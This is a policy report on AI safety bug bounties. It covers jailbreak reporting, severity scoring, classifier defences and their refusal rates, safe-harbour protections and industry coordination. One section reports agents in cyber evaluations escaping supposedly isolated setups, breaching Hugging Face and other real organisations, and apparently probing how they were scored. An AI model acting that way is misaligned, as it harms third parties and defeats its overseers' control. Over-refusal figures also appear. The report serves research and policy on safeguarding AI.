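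Even a reliable attack can be hard to reproduce if the report leaves out how the hunter reached the model, because the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. Developers consulted for *FLARE-AI*, a proposed common reporting system, said they need to know the model, version, access route and location. Most of the reporting forms *FLARE-AI* examined ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. At DEF CON, the panel discovered while reading reports that the organisers had connected OLMo to its safety filter in an unexpectedly permissive way. When the filter detected a harmful request, it told OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer itself. Many of the reported jailbreaks were therefore partly due to the set-up.

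In a few cases, the bounty hunter can't lawfully supply the evidence. If a model generates sexual images of children, possessing or submitting them may be a crime, so a bounty programme needs a separate procedure for these reports.

### Rating how much harm an answer adds

The severity of a harmful answer depends on how much it adds to what the person could already find or do. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to recite textbook chemistry may embarrass its developer without helping anyone build a weapon. An answer that corrects the one mistake stopping someone from building one could be far more dangerous, even if it looks unremarkable.

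OpenAI's search-engine exclusion is a simple version of this test. It works well for isolated facts but is less useful when a model gathers scattered material, adapts it to the user's circumstances and answers follow-up questions, because a user might be able to find each fact publicly without being able to get the same help.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a more precise method. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model wrote a scoring rubric for each question, and several further model calls graded the answers. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of the rubric's criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that produced harmful answers to more than five questions counted as a high-risk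 vulnerability.

This measures how much of the model's ability an attacker recovers, which is not quite the same as added harm. A complete jailbreak gets a high score even if it adds little harm because the unguarded model is hardly better than a textbook. But if the unguarded model is much better than any other source, an answer with 40% of its detail could be dangerous and still score below the threshold. To measure added harm, a host would need to compare what people can do with and without the model, and it could hardly run such a study for every report.

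Jailbreaks can also make a model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Both attacks got around safeguards, but the second would probably give an attacker more useful answers.

Severity ratings also go out of date quickly. The same jailbreak becomes more serious when it works on a more capable model, and less serious when the information it reveals becomes widely available. Levermore adds in his Rethink Priorities report that the harm from a flaw may not immediately lose the developer money, which gives the developer less reason to rate the flaw as severe.

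### Three ways to repair a flaw

A programmer can often fix a software bug by changing the lines of code that cause it. When a language model gives a dangerous answer, there are usually no such lines to change, but the developer can retrain the model, add a classifier (a separate model that screens inputs or outputs) or restrict a product feature.

**Retraining** changes the model itself, so the repair should carry over to every product that uses the new version. But the same parameters also serve harmless requests, so retraining may affect those too. *BioFirewall* (2026) compares how often three Claude models refused to engage with toxin sequences and with benign biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the benign sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins, 76.4%, but only 6.6% of the benign sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either.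 Two models with similar caution towards dangerous material can therefore differ almost sixfold in how often they refuse legitimate requests. These refusals might come from training, attached filters or both, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining.

Training also leaves many attacks unblocked. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude blocked only 14% of a set of advanced jailbreak attempts on its own and more than 95% with added classifiers.

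Developers can replace **classifiers** without retraining the main model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, their original system added 23% to compute and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made it hard to deploy. Their latest design uses two stages. A probe that needs very little compute reads the main model's internal activity during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer. According to Anthropic, this design adds about 1% to compute.

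The paper compares four systems, including a rebuilt version of the older design:

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
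| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is impressive, but the ranking by robustness is less certain because the last three systems differ by only a handful of discoveries. If the final system were as vulnerable as the two-stage one, testers would have expected to find between one and two serious attacks, and they found one. They found no universal jailbreak of the final system in roughly 1,700 hours of testing. The bounty programme's participants didn't find one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

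At a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, a service that handled 100 million requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them, though some of those would be real attempts at misuse. People in a few professions probably receive most of the mistaken refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe by itself, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A biologist might therefore be refused far more often than once in 2,000 requests.

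Restricting a feature is often the most direct repair for an agent. A developer can stop it from sending email, for instance, or require permission before it opens a file. This can prevent harm even if the model still falls for the attack, but it makes the agent less useful. *Ajar* (2026) measures this loss by counting the actions that a task legitimately requires but a defence refuses. Of four defences tested with the same two models, CaMeL refused the most such actions. With Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions, it refused nearly five times as much legitimate work as Permission Assistant, which in its starting configuration also allowed the fewest excess actions with that model. A developer may therefore be able to make an agent safer without making it refuse more legitimate work, by choosing a better defence.

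Some developers decide that fixing a flaw isn't worth the loss of usefulness. GitHub's policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, is to "accept the low risk as a security/usability tradeoff". A correct report of such a flaw might therefore not lead to a fix.

### Does slow repair undermine a bounty?

Levermore expected safety bounties to be less successful than software bounties because many AI flaws could not be fixed until a later version of the model. When a company can patch a bug quickly, the hunter sees a result, the company gets a safer product for its money, and both can tell that the programme worked. He argued that slow repair would weaken or remove all three benefits.

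The OLMo event partly supports him. The panel corrected the model card within two days but left the jailbreaks to be addressed in later versions of the model and its filter. The correction warned responsible users not to rely on OLMo for legal advice, but it didn't stop the model from giving it. Quick fixes seem more plausible when a flaw in an AI product resembles an ordinary security fault, such as the prompt injection that Cursor patched. The public record doesn't show how quickly the largest developers fix jailbreaks, because they rarely publish the reports they receive.

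His argument is weaker than it was in 2023 because developers can now update a classifier between model releases, at least in the areas it covers. However, the weaknesses that Cunningham and colleagues found in the older classifier design led them to change its structure, which takes much more work than an overnight patch.

Hunters may get useful feedback even when flaws aren't fixed quickly. At DEF CON, the model stayed the same, but hunters learned from talking with the judges, and the security engineer's reports improved as a result. Hosts can also measure a programme's success without patching each flaw. Anthropic counted serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts across successive systems and reused thousands of testers' exchanges to compare defences.

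Developers' profit motive for buying reports is harder to assess. The large rewards for universal jailbreaks show that developers still have some reason to buy reports even when flaws are slow to fix, but these rewards cover only a few areas where OpenAI and Anthropic already maintain special safeguards. Outside those areas, Levermore's argument still seems mostly right, since a developer would be paying for reports of flaws that it may not be able to act on for months.

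### When one flaw affects several developers

An attack developed against one company's model may also work on its competitors' models. Developers train on similar text with similar methods, so their models can share weaknesses even if the companies share no code. Longpre et al. (2025), in *Position*, note that jailbreaks and other flaws that transfer this way are prevalent. One developer's model may also be built into many other companies' products, each with its own settings and filters.

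Several companies' AI systems can share a flaw, which makes repair a collective problem. If the hunter publishes the flaw after one developer fixes it, attackers can try it on the other systems, but waiting for everyone delays publication until the slowest company has finished. The FLARE-AI team found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, so the hunter usually has to find and complete a separate form for each company. Piao and colleagues mention an earlier team that reported a single flaw to the makers of several commercial language systems and received little response. Most of the companies had not fixed the flaw at the time.

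*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a workshop version of the argument by Longpre et al., proposes coordination centres for flaws that transfer between developers' systems. A centre could notify companies together, though each would still have to test and repair its own systems. Without such an arrangement, a developer can reasonably worry that an outside bounty could reveal its weaknesses while it is still working on a fix.

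### What a host can promise to pay for

A host can avoid some of these disputes by defining in advance what earns a prize. Levermore compares three kinds of criteria, and each leaves something out.

With a **fixed question set**, a hunter wins by getting the model to answer questions that its developer wants it to refuse. The host can score everyone the same way and repeat the test on later models. Levermore expected this format to attract a wide range of people because the task is fairly easy to understand. However, it misses dangers that aren't on the list. A model could resist all eight of Anthropic's weapons questions and still help someone commit fraud. If the rules require a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets only one question answered doesn't count, even when that answer is the dangerous one. A developer that knows the questions may also improve its defences on those topics without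 making the model safer elsewhere.

Under a **capability threshold**, a programme pays for evidence that a model can do something evaluators have defined as dangerous, such as copying itself to another computer. Levermore preferred this option. He thought that precise criteria would justify prizes of up to $1 million and attract very skilled people, although he expected nobody to win the largest prizes in a first trial. Fewer hunters could compete, and a successful demonstration could cause harm if someone ran it outside a controlled environment. A threshold would also not cover a model that often deceives its users in small ways, because that takes no remarkable ability.

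An **expert panel** can reward a flaw that nobody anticipated. It is also the easiest option to set up, because the developer doesn't have to specify every criterion beforehand. But hunters can't predict whether the judges will agree with them. People who had organised AI prizes told Levermore that subjective criteria made established researchers less willing to take part. He also worried about bias if the judges came from the company under test. The change of rules at DEF CON shows that even a well-meaning panel may disappoint people who have already done the work.

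Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR AI, suggested a way to reduce that uncertainty. A hunter would propose a type of flaw to investigate, and the organisers would agree a price for a successful demonstration before the work began. The organisers would have to do an extra round of review, and the approach suits planned research better than accidental discoveries.

Brundage and colleagues argued in 2020 that better safety metrics would make bounties easier to compare, but that people would still need a way to report problems the metrics didn't capture. A host could reserve its large prizes for flaws that meet precise criteria and set aside a smaller sum for a panel to award for other findings. The developer would then know most of its possible costs in advance, and bounty hunters could still report unexpected flaws.

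## What could a company lose by joining an outside programme?

A developer that joins an outside bounty programme gives up some control over who learns about its flaws and when. Finding out which of the possible consequences companies worry about is harder than listing them. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to Johnson's (2026) requests for comment for *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, an article about a new scheme to protect outside researchers.

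Most of the commercial and legal reasons on record come from people outside the companies. Levermore interviewed eleven people for his Rethink Priorities report, including three who worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, but he doesn't attribute any commercial worries to those three by name. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) takes most of its list of barriers from Lance Eliot, an AI scientist who wrote about what might put companies off. Neither this paper nor Levermore's report included a survey of companies.

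Companies do seem reluctant to offer bias bounties. The market research firm Forrester predicted that many major companies would offer them, or something similar, in 2022. But when Kucenko and colleagues searched in November 2024, Twitter was the only company they could find that had run a bias bounty on its own AI tool.

### Bad publicity and implied guilt

Levermore thought developers might want to avoid public examples of their products misbehaving. He tentatively expected bounties for AI harms to get worse press than bounties for software faults, because AI harms more often affect the public. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) attributes the lack of outside testing to companies' "fear of exposing flaws in their products". Eliot wrote that launching a bounty might look like an admission that the product is biased. These are all inferences by people outside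 the companies.

Twitter's experience only partly shows what a company could lose, because Twitter had little left to admit by the time it offered prizes. Users had been complaining about its image-cropping tool since 2020, and the company had already published its own analysis and partly withdrawn the tool. Even so, Kucenko and colleagues report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch praised the experiment but complained that Twitter had opened up a "relatively unimportant algorithm" while keeping its timeline and advertising systems closed. A company considering a bounty on its main product could reasonably expect harsher coverage.

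The best reply to worries about bad publicity is that many flaws come out anyway. People already post jailbreaks on social media, and a bounty gives them a reason to tell the developer first. The company should therefore count only the extra bad publicity that a bounty causes, and subtract any that it prevents. Akash Wasil told Levermore that public testing of Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, did very little harm and got policymakers interested in AI safety. That is a good argument for publicity for people who want more regulation, but it may not reassure a company that doesn't.

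The worry that joining implies guilt seems weaker. About 40% of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues examined already ran bug bounties, and customers presumably don't see those as admissions of fault. People should also infer less about any one developer when a programme covers several. Levermore suggested gentler names such as "feedback contest" or "collaborative safeguarding", but I doubt a name would help much once journalists have the examples.

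A finding could also be expensive even if it gets no publicity. Kucenko and colleagues note that a bounty might show that a company needs to rebuild a model with new data or withdraw it. The product would be defective with or without the bounty, but after the finding the company could no longer plausibly put off the decision.

### Evidence for a lawsuit

A bounty report creates a dated record that a company knew about a flaw. If the company takes months to fix it and someone is hurt in the meantime, the injured person's lawyers would probably seek that record. This concern is an inference, not a reason a developer has given for refusing a bounty. Mondaq's legal commentary *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* covers a related question. It lists liability and confidentiality among the considerations for companies thinking about voluntarily sharing software flaws through new public and private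 schemes.

Companies have shown they dislike test results being used in court, at least over copyright. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to build its case. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) also found that the licence for Meta's Llama 2 ended a user's access if the model's outputs were used in intellectual property litigation. The image-generation company Midjourney threatened to recover its costs from users who knowingly infringed someone's rights.

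The best reply also comes from the Times case. The newspaper collected its evidence without being invited into a bounty, so staying out of a programme does not stop potential opponents from doing the same. A record of prompt repair might even help a company show that it took reasonable care, although this works much better for flaws that the company can fix quickly, and many AI flaws take longer. A developer's lawyers could sensibly ask for agreement on what the host will record, who can read it and how the host would respond to a court order.

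### Trade secrets

Levermore lists leaks of training details and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) among the risks of a bounty, mainly where hunters get more access than ordinary users. He also worries that one leak would make developers less willing to run bounties afterwards. OpenAI's safety bounty pays for reports of outputs that reveal proprietary information, so the company clearly cares about this kind of loss, but this is not the same as citing trade secrets as a reason to stay out of an outside programme.

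If hunters use only the public version of a model, the programme exposes little that a paying customer couldn't already see. Deeper access would probably produce better findings, but it could also expose more. Levermore suggests confidentiality agreements, tools that let hunters run tests without extracting the weights, or a secure room where they can inspect a model but not take anything away. However, he thinks developers would be extremely unlikely to let an independent organisation control such access. A first outside programme could do without deeper access, though it would miss some flaws.

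Kucenko and colleagues point out that confidentiality agreements may also put off testers who object to secrecy or think the company should answer publicly for its mistakes. These may be the very people an independent programme hopes to attract.

### Spreading dangerous knowledge

Hjalmar Wijk, then a researcher at ARC Evals (now METR, a non-profit that tests AI models), told Levermore that hunters might share techniques that others then use to cause harm. He thought the risk should be explored more seriously. OpenAI runs its biological bounties in private, under non-disclosure agreements, which is consistent with this concern.

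Alex Rice, the chief technology officer of HackerOne, gave Levermore the usual reply from software security, which is that if a model can help with something dangerous, well-resourced people with bad intentions will probably find out, so it is better for well-intentioned people to find out first. He also said that people very rarely learn ethical hacking and then move into crime. Rice's company sells bounties, so his view calls for some caution, but he was in a good position to know how bounty hunters behave.

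I think his first argument depends on whether the developer can block the technique once someone discovers it. If so, finding it early is a clear gain, but otherwise the bounty has mostly increased the number of people who know about it. Levermore recognised this difficulty and suggested that a serious enough finding could justify shutting off access to the model until the developer had a fix. A company would be reluctant to give an outside judge that power. The case for a small private programme looks strong to me for biological and chemical weapons, while Rice's argument works better for ordinary fraud or prompt injection, where attackers already have plenty of motivation and practice.

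### Staff time and difficult hunters

Companies have been most open about the burden of reading reports. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated submissions (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). One of Levermore's contacts told him they would run more bounties at AI companies if they had the capacity. The burden of reading reports is the best-supported reason in this section, though GitHub's reports concerned security rather than safety.

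Levermore expected a trial programme to need $50,000 to $500,000 and one to six months of full-time work. An outside host could do much of that work, including the first round of triage, so the workload is an unusual reason to prefer an in-house scheme. But the developer's own engineers would still have to examine serious reports, and they could not simply close the queue during a busy product launch. OpenAI has much more control over its invited red-teaming network. It chooses whom to call on, and some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year.

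Higher prizes can add to the burden by attracting people who investigate superficially and submit anything that might win. Eliot also imagined bounty hunters pressing a company for larger payments. Anthropic's promise not to sue already excludes researchers who make threats or demand payment as a condition of disclosure, and HackerOne says that withholding a finding until somebody pays may be inconsistent with good faith. An outside programme could easily copy these rules.

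### Losing control of the timing

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) contains one of the few explicit company statements on any of these points. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities and says, "We ask only to coordinate on the timing of such disclosures", to prevent harm to its services, customers and others. The rule itself is stricter than this sounds, because researchers must keep a vulnerability secret until Anthropic gives them written notice, and the policy sets no deadline for that notice.

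The policy is about conventional security faults, but the same reasoning applies at least as well to a dangerous jailbreak. That reasoning supports delaying disclosure, but not blocking it indefinitely. Many software vendors already accept a disclosure period of about 90 days. A developer could reasonably ask for longer if fixing a flaw required retraining or if the flaw affected several companies, but it should then have to explain the delay to someone.

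### What companies lose when they promise not to sue

Outside researchers already test models without companies' agreement, and the companies' terms of service make this risky for them. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited many of the things safety researchers need to do, such as jailbreaking a model or getting around its safeguards. A company could close a researcher's account, often without explanation or appeal, or take legal action.

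Losing an account may be the more immediate worry for researchers, because a single project can end their access to a model they depend on for other work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author, repeatedly lost his account while investigating whether Midjourney reproduced copyrighted images. New accounts cost money, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses. In a talk of the same title, the speaker added that researchers worry about losing the chance of a job at these companies.

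Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They found that only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when enforcing their usage policies, and found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Some companies had special access programmes for researchers but often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected. Many researchers had the impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

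These impressions came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They admit that their sample leaves out people who were too worried to start, and it probably overrepresents people with a complaint. They withheld details of most suspensions to protect the researchers' anonymity, which makes the cases hard to check. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes companies as "implicitly threatening to ban" people who expose flaws. That may be a little overstated for OpenAI, since the longer paper describes its enforcement as often lax.

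"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" asks companies for two protections. The first is a **legal safe harbour**, in which a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. The company would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and would not bring claims under the copyright law that forbids breaking technical locks. It would also waive any conflicting terms of service and, if somebody else sued the researcher, say publicly that the work was in good faith. The promise would cover research into any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, as well as security faults.

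Under a **technical safe harbour**, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for such research. It would offer prompt, independent review of research proposals, run a transparent appeals process and reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect privacy, avoid damaging systems and keep details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

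A company might object that attackers would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection depends on what someone actually did, so a person who broke the rules could not rely on it afterwards. I find this convincing for lawsuits but less so for account suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to block a suspicious user before it knows whether that user is breaking the rules. They accept that telling researchers from attackers is difficult, and suggest letting universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse through their access keys. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data.

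A company's legal promise also cannot protect a researcher from criminal charges, for instance over generating illegal images. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the anti-hacking law. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told Johnson that the department's language does not necessarily apply to all AI research.

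The authors released an open letter with the paper. Their blog post announcing it, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, reported signatures from hundreds of researchers, practitioners and advocates. Longpre and Appel (2025) followed up with *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, which provides legal language for companies to adopt and proposes paying people who report flaws.

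### Who has adopted these protections

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the 2024 paper, though the paper's authors thought the boundaries were still unclear. OpenAI's bounty page on Bugcrowd then promised protection for research on model issues that followed its policy, but the company normally paid nothing for that research. This shows that a company can offer legal protection without paying a bounty. Cohere permitted stress tests and adversarial attacks with appropriate disclosure, but made no explicit legal promise.

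Anthropic's 2025 policy is much narrower. It covers technical vulnerabilities in the company's websites and systems and excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic welcomes emails about jailbreaks, but the policy's promise not to sue does not appear to cover the testing that finds them. Anthropic also reserves the right to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, which Longpre and colleagues had asked companies to stop doing. People accepted into its private jailbreak bounty presumably have permission to do this testing under that programme's terms.

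In January 2026 HackerOne gave its customers a ready-made alternative, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service, promises not to sue or report the researcher, and agrees to make the researcher's good faith known if a third party sues. The protection covers tests for any "unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include safety flaws. The statement does not include the appeals process or independent review that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

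HackerOne puts a badge on the company's page, which makes adoption easy to spot. But adoption doesn't change which flaws the company's programme accepts, so a developer could display the badge and still refuse to pay for jailbreaks. Johnson's article on the launch doesn't name any adopters. On this evidence, OpenAI has adopted part of the legal protection, HackerOne offers most of it to others, and nobody has clearly adopted the full technical version.

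*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a post by the disclosure project Disclose.io, found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in ten US state bills on frontier AI. Such research includes using a model to test other software, so it differs slightly from testing the model itself, but the finding suggests that researchers will depend on companies' promises for some time.

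### When the test harms somebody else

Longpre and colleagues wrote mainly about people who type prompts into a model, but tests of agents can do damage directly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

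On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Some of the year's incidents occurred in tests run with Irregular, an outside contractor. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had temporarily halted external cyber evaluations. The US government was meanwhile setting up its own tests, and the White House finalised a voluntary framework only weeks after the breaches, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

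None of these tests was part of a public bounty. Developers or professionals working with them ran the tests and still failed to contain the agents. I take this as fairly strong evidence against letting anonymous hunters test a powerful agent's hacking abilities on their own computers, where the host would have even less control. In 2023, Levermore warned that hunters might run dangerous tests on real systems and recommended a yearly review of whether public testing was still safe. He thought it possible but unlikely that bounties would become too risky, which now looks too optimistic for this one kind of test.

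A safe harbour doesn't cover harm to third parties, because a developer can't give permission on behalf of an organisation that never agreed to take part. HackerOne's statement says explicitly that it does not bind third parties. If a test escaped, the victim might sue the hunter despite the developer's support for the hunter, and might also sue the developer and the host. Any programme that gives agents network access needs someone to check the isolation before testing starts, watch the test while it runs, and stop it if something goes wrong. It also needs agreement on who warns and compensates any victim.

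The halt shows that outside testers can lose too, because a company under pressure can suspend external work within days, stopping any programme that depends on its access. But the incidents are a poor reason to refuse every kind of bounty. Testing a chatbot for wrong medical advice or biased answers doesn't require giving the model any tools, so the model can't break into anyone's network during the test.

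### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to join an outside bounty programme for a year. The figures below are all invented and cover only the company's own gains and losses. For uncertain events, I multiply the cost or benefit by the chance that it happens.

| Item | Assumption | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes | The developer's share of the prize fund | −$150,000 |
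| Triage | One hour for each of 1,000 reports, and ten more for each of 120 valid ones, at $100 an hour | −$220,000 |
| Bad publicity | 10% chance of losing $3 million | −$300,000 |
| Legal claims | 1% chance of losing $20 million | −$200,000 |
| Harm avoided | Chance of a $50 million incident falls from 4% to 3% | +$500,000 |
| Talent found | Two hires, each saving $50,000 in recruitment | +$100,000 |
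| Trust gained | 5% chance of $3 million in extra profit | +$150,000 |
| **Balance** | | **−$120,000** |

The share of valid reports is similar to the Pentagon's. With these numbers, the company should stay out. But the result is close enough that any one of several changes would reverse it, while some others would make it clearly worse.

| If only this changes | New balance |
|---|---|
| The host filters out invalid reports before the developer sees them | −$32,000 |
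| A charity or government pays for the prizes | +$30,000 |
| The chance of the publicity loss falls to 5% | +$30,000 |
| The chance of an incident falls to 2.5% instead of 3% | +$130,000 |
| The chance of the legal loss rises to 2% | −$320,000 |
| There is also a 1% chance that a test harms a third party, at a cost of $10 million | −$220,000 |

Prizes are only about a sixth of the costs. Publicity and legal claims make up more than half, but nobody has measured those amounts. A host may therefore persuade more developers to join by negotiating disclosure terms than by raising money. Halving the publicity risk would change the decision here, and the company should use the lower figure anyway if half of the embarrassing findings would have become public without the bounty. A cautious company might still refuse, because a 1% chance of losing $20 million can feel much worse than a certain bill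 for $200,000.

The calculation also leaves out damage to people outside the company. Suppose the incident would do another $200 million of damage to them. Reducing its probability by one percentage point would then be worth $2 million to them, so the programme would be well worth running even though the developer loses $120,000 by joining. These figures are invented, but they illustrate Levermore's argument that safety is a public good. If a charity paid the $150,000 in prizes, joining would be worthwhile for the company and the public would get a very good return on the charity's money.

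## Do industry bodies and public rules make joining easier or harder?

In the invented example above, a company would lose $120,000 by joining an outside bounty that was worth far more to everyone else. It might join if its rivals did too, or if a government made joining cheaper. The obvious industry body to bring rivals together is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

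### Who runs the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It deals with the most capable general-purpose models and concentrates on severe risks to public safety, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking. In their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders promised to share information about risks and to follow good practice in responsible disclosure from fields such as cybersecurity, but they didn't mention bounties.

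The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit with 501(c)(6) status, the US tax category for business associations. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), its executive director told a House subcommittee that the forum has a policy against lobbying. The forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The board has six members, one from each member company, and four of them work in policy or public affairs. An organiser who asks the forum to back a bounty is therefore asking representatives of the companies, most of whom handle relations with governments and the public.

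To join the forum, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of taking safety seriously, and intends to contribute. xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, the three companies for which the Future of Life Institute recorded no bounty, are not members, so a scheme that worked only through the forum would leave them out.

The forum has come closest to paying for outside challenges through the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which the forum's founding members set up in late 2023 with donors including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. These grants paid for proposed work, whether or not the recipients found a flaw.

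A bounty could still use some of that work. One grantee wrote 322 questions that test whether a model can help someone troubleshoot virus experiments, and another wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. A host could adapt material like this into a fixed question set if it kept the dangerous parts private.

Money is probably not the obstacle. The forum says it has allocated more than $10 million through its partnership with the fund, which would leave less than $2 million. That would probably still cover a trial bounty, which Levermore estimated at $50,000 to $500,000. The forum plans to spend the remainder on narrowly scoped research into urgent problems.

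### Would the forum resist an outside bounty?

None of the forum's documents discussed here records an outside challenge that the forum joined, funded or turned down. Any claim that it would resist one is therefore a prediction, best based on what it has published about outside testing.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its members use outside testers. A developer may ask them to rerun its own tests, try different methods or supply expertise it lacks. The forum says these assessments can "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes. Developers engage the testers at the times, and in the depth, that seem most likely to produce useful results. Testers should receive only the information they need, keep it confidential and show beforehand that they can handle it securely.

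A public bounty works very differently, because participants select themselves and reports arrive at any time. However, the forum accepts that people might discover the most dangerous attacks only after release, when many adversaries probe a system. This is one of the better arguments for a bounty, although the forum doesn't recommend one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a list that runs to September 2025, has no title about bounties or outside contests either. Titles are weak evidence, since a paper on another subject could discuss bounties or contests.

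The Frontier Model Forum's views on reporting rules are more encouraging for anyone proposing a co-designed scheme. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends that whoever defines a reportable incident consult the companies that will have to report. It also warns that vague definitions produce many useless reports and make companies' figures impossible to compare. Organisers could make much the same case for consulting companies on a bounty's scope and defining it clearly.

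Based on these documents, the forum seems more likely to accept a private programme for biological or hacking jailbreaks, with rules its members helped write, than a public contest that ranks companies by name. Its answer to an actual invitation would be much better evidence.

### How members already share flaws

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all the forum's members signed in March 2025. Under it, they may share information with each other about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, threats to their models, and signs that a model has acquired a dangerous capability. The agreement covers only severe risks, and only members can take part.

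According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, its members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and repositories of jailbreaks. The forum also plans a trial with AI companies outside its membership. This partly updates the finding of the FLARE-AI team, which saw little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. A biological jailbreak that a hunter reports to OpenAI could now reach Anthropic or Google without the hunter submitting a second form. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, because the forum hasn't published the number of reports or the repairs that followed.

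The channel performs some functions of the disclosure coordination centre that Longpre and Appel proposed, but only for members and only for the most serious risks. Bounty hunters can't send reports to it directly. Someone who finds that several chatbots give dangerous mental health advice would still have to contact each company.

The Frontier Model Forum also says in its 2026 brief that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability. This is one of the few statements by an industry body about the worries in the previous section. It concerns confidential exchanges between companies, and a programme that published its findings would presumably make these fears stronger.

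Competition law also makes joining harder. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law. A joint bounty would require rivals to agree on prizes and publication dates, so their lawyers would probably want to know whether that is legal before anyone signed. An independent host could help by dealing with each company separately.

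### A common scale for jailbreaks

The forum has also drafted something that an outside host could use directly. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it has proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks that help someone carry out cyberattacks, and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. Each jailbreak gets a score from zero to three on four questions:

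| Question | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How much capability does the attacker gain? | No more than existing models or tools offer | About as much as from a model with no safeguards |
| How widely does the jailbreak work? | For one action or target | For at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without a redesign |
| How easy is it to deploy? | An expert must keep steering the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
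| How easy is it to discover? | It takes heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

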